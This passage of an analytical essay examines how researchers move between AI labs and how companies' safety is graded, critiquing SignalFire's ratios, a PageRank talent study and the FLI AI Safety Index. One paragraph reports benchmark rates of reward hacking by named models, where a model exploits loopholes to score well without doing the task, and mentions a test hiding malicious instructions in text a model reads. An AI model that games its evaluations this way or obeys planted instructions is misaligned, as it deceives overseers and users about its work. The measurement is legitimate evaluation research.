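
SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It did not explain whether it had adjusted these ratios for company size, which makes a large difference. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500. If 40 engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic in a year and 5 move the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. But that is 2% of OpenAI's engineers and 1% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI is only twice as likely to switch. SignalFire conceded that some of the imbalance with DeepMind was to be expected because DeepMind's team was larger and had existed longer.

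Growth distorts the ratios too. A company hiring quickly has more vacancies for its rivals' staff to fill, and its own recent recruits have a financial reason to wait for their shares to vest. SignalFire also measured how many engineers each company hires for every one it loses, according to the technology news site OODA Loop: 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. A company with 1,000 engineers that loses 100 a year would score 2.68 if it hired 268 and 1.17 if it hired 117, although its engineers were equally likely to leave in both cases.

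SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in AI companies. It normally uses its data to help those companies, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), a newsletter about software engineering. The report therefore advertises SignalFire's data, which is a reason to be careful with its more striking claims, though not to assume they are false. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to its culture, staff autonomy and Claude's popularity among developers, and does not mention safety.

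In June 2026, *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) again used SignalFire's data to rank Anthropic first for retention. But SignalFire's (2026) annual report, published the same month, did not repeat the ratios or give retention for each laboratory. It treated six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI, as one group and found that their mix of staff increasingly resembled that of big technology firms, especially in sales, marketing and design. This fits the prediction that competition makes parent and spinoff more alike, at least in the staff they employ.

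Counting named researchers in press reports avoids some of these problems but creates others. Keenable, a website that compiles such reports, has published three counts of moves between leading laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) found 14 moves and described a flow into OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) found 41, of which 24 ended at Meta, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) found 51. Because the totals differ more than threefold and the main destination also varies, such counts cannot settle which company is winning the competition for researchers.

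### Does a company's place in the network matter?

Academic researchers have used much larger datasets. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started with about 535 million employment records and followed moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms and counted a move as a flow of AI talent if the job the person left matched.

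They then scored each company with PageRank, a method that gives a high score to companies that hire from other high-scoring companies. The score of company i is

PR_i = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × Σ_j (PR_j × w_ji / s_j)

where N is the number of companies, w_ji is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i, and s_j is the total number who left j for other companies in the network. For example, if a company with a score of 0.10 loses 20 AI workers and 5 of them join company i, they add 0.85 × 0.10 × 5/20, or about 0.02, to i's score.

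When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for its size and assets. The link with earnings was weaker, and chance could more easily explain it. Companies whose rank jumped sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies whose rank did not, but there was no clear rise in their earnings.

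Li and colleagues suggest that recruits may bring useful knowledge, but also that good prospects may attract both investors and staff. Their data cannot separate these explanations. The data also do not cover the main companies in the AI splits, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no listed shares in those years and DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. The score is also of limited use for studying departures, because a company's score can rise because of whom it hires but does not directly fall because of whom it loses.

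Where recruits come from may matter as well. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied moves among more than 16,000 American companies and found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested in AI, but mainly if those firms had few layers of management and experimented quickly. They think workers at such firms develop broader skills. The finding supports the idea that people take know-how with them when they change jobs, but it doesn't show whether they also take habits of careful testing. A habit of rapid experiment could help productivity while making caution harder.

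### Do safety-minded staff leave OpenAI?

None of these datasets distinguishes safety researchers from other AI staff. Fletcher and Khan (2026) attempt a similar distinction in *Pathways to AGI*, which maps the careers of about 60 leading figures at some 40 organisations. They conclude that safety-minded people consistently leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. They argue that this pattern concentrates safety research outside the largest laboratory.

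Leike, Schulman and Anthropic's founders fit the first half of the claim, and Zoph and Metz fit the second. But there are many exceptions. Murati left, though she had run much of OpenAI's product work. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao stayed and continued their safety research. Lilian Weng, who had been responsible for safety at OpenAI, reportedly returned. Scandinaro, Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI and worked on safety.

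The choice of cases may make the pattern look stronger than it is. Fletcher and Khan chose people with important leadership roles, and most of the moves they describe are famous. They also don't say how they decided who is safety-minded. They write that Anthropic's founders all left over OpenAI's approach to safety, but the split also involved distrust, office politics and control of research. If Fletcher and Khan judged researchers partly by where they went, people who joined Anthropic would tend to count as safety-minded, which would make the claim hard to disprove.

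A proper test would compare the rates at which safety researchers and other staff leave. If a company loses 30 of its 100 safety researchers and 270 of its 900 other staff, both groups have shrunk by 30%. But journalists may write about all 30 safety researchers and only a few of the others, so a study of well-known departures would wrongly find that safety researchers left at a higher rate. Kokotajlo's count suggests that OpenAI's losses of safety researchers in 2024 were unusual, but he did not count departures among the company's other staff.

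Fletcher and Khan also expect safety research at Anthropic or Thinking Machines to have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's researchers can read Anthropic's papers, and OpenAI soon copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework. Fletcher and Khan's argument is stronger for authority, because OpenAI cannot copy that from a paper.

### Safety grades at parent and spinoff

The broadest comparison of safety practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas and decided how to weight each one. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

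| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D |

The letter grades can be misleading because the institute appears to round scores down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect a very small change in its score.

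Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly matches what its founders said. The widest gap is in governance, which covers legal structure and whistleblower protection. This fits Dario Amodei's later explanation that he left because he could not trust OpenAI's leaders. But the two companies received the same grade for existential safety, the area closest to the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's founders warned about. OpenAI also scored slightly higher on risk assessment, partly because of its wider range of tests and outside testers.

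The gap between parent and spinoff is also not especially large. Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, while OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than DeepMind, with which it had no comparable split. The priorities of Anthropic's founders could explain its lead over OpenAI, but companies with separate histories differ by nearly as much.

Musk presented xAI as perhaps the best path to AI safety, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. xAI had scored 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July. Its score roughly halved over a year in which most of its remaining co-founders left. The drop cannot show that the departures made xAI less safe, because Grok's image scandal fell in the same period and the institute has since added indicators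 on major incidents and military use.

The index measures openness as well as safety. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company responded to the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did, and xAI did not. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which favors companies that share the institute's opinions. A careful company that published nothing would score badly, which is one reason the index can't be used to judge whether Safe Superintelligence is as safe as its name implies.

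The leading companies also did poorly by the reviewers' absolute standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its policy.

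The start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that compares companies' models, rather than their policies, on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind.

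The companies' ranking therefore depends on the test, and even on which of a company's models Gray Swan chose. OpenAI did better than Anthropic on reward hacking, although Anthropic had the higher grade for safety practice. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter is also the OpenAI director who became chair of the board's safety committee, so the tracker is less independent of OpenAI than of the other companies.

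### Who counts as safety staff, and what would have happened otherwise

Counting safety staff requires a definition of safety work, and job titles do not provide one. Fletcher and Khan list Benjamin Mann's role at OpenAI as "technical staff". Jacob Coxon built models at Anthropic and left because he feared them. Some counts of AGI safety staff would omit Andrea Vallone, who studied how a chatbot should treat distressed users. Reorganisations like those at Google and OpenAI also change the count, even if nobody's work changes.

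It is also hard to know where people would have worked otherwise. Josh Engels left DeepMind for METR after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI. If he would have left DeepMind anyway, METR's gain was a loss for Anthropic or OpenAI, though a table of moves would record it as a loss for DeepMind. How much a company loses when someone leaves also depends on what they could have achieved by staying, which in Leike's case may have been little, and on who replaces them.

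The people who join a company may make it safer, or they may join because it is already safer. Anthropic published its first safety policy eight months before Leike arrived, so he cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to attract him. A source told Axios that Amodei worried about recruits who came for the money and not the mission. As Anthropic's shares rise in value, a researcher's decision to join becomes weaker evidence of her view of its safety.

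### The records that would help

To answer these questions, researchers would need personnel records from every leading laboratory, including records of people who never moved. These should list each employee's dates, team, manager, percentage of time spent on safety, unvested stock and competing job offers, and should separate resignations from dismissals. Someone outside the companies would have to define safety work before seeing who had left, so that nobody could adjust the definition to suit the result.

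Each quarter, the companies would also report how much money and computing power their safety teams requested and received, how senior each team's leader was, and whether the team's objections delayed or changed a release. Outside evaluators would run the same tests on every company's models. With these records, researchers could see whether safety work declined after people left or had already been declining before, a question the dispute over Leike's computing power leaves open.

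If safety work declined after staff left, the timing alone would not prove that their departures caused the decline. A better comparison would use departures unrelated to safety, such as moves because of illness or a partner's job. If safety work usually suffered after those departures, the loss of staff would be the likely reason. Researchers could also compare people who had offers from the same two companies and chose differently, to learn how much the employer changed what they could do.

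The records would contain sensitive information about named people, so an outside organisation would have to hold them securely and publish only totals. There are also too few leading laboratories for reliable statistics about whole companies, so researchers would have to compare teams within them. As a smaller start, each company could publish every quarter how many people work on safety, using one shared definition, and how many had joined, left or changed teams.
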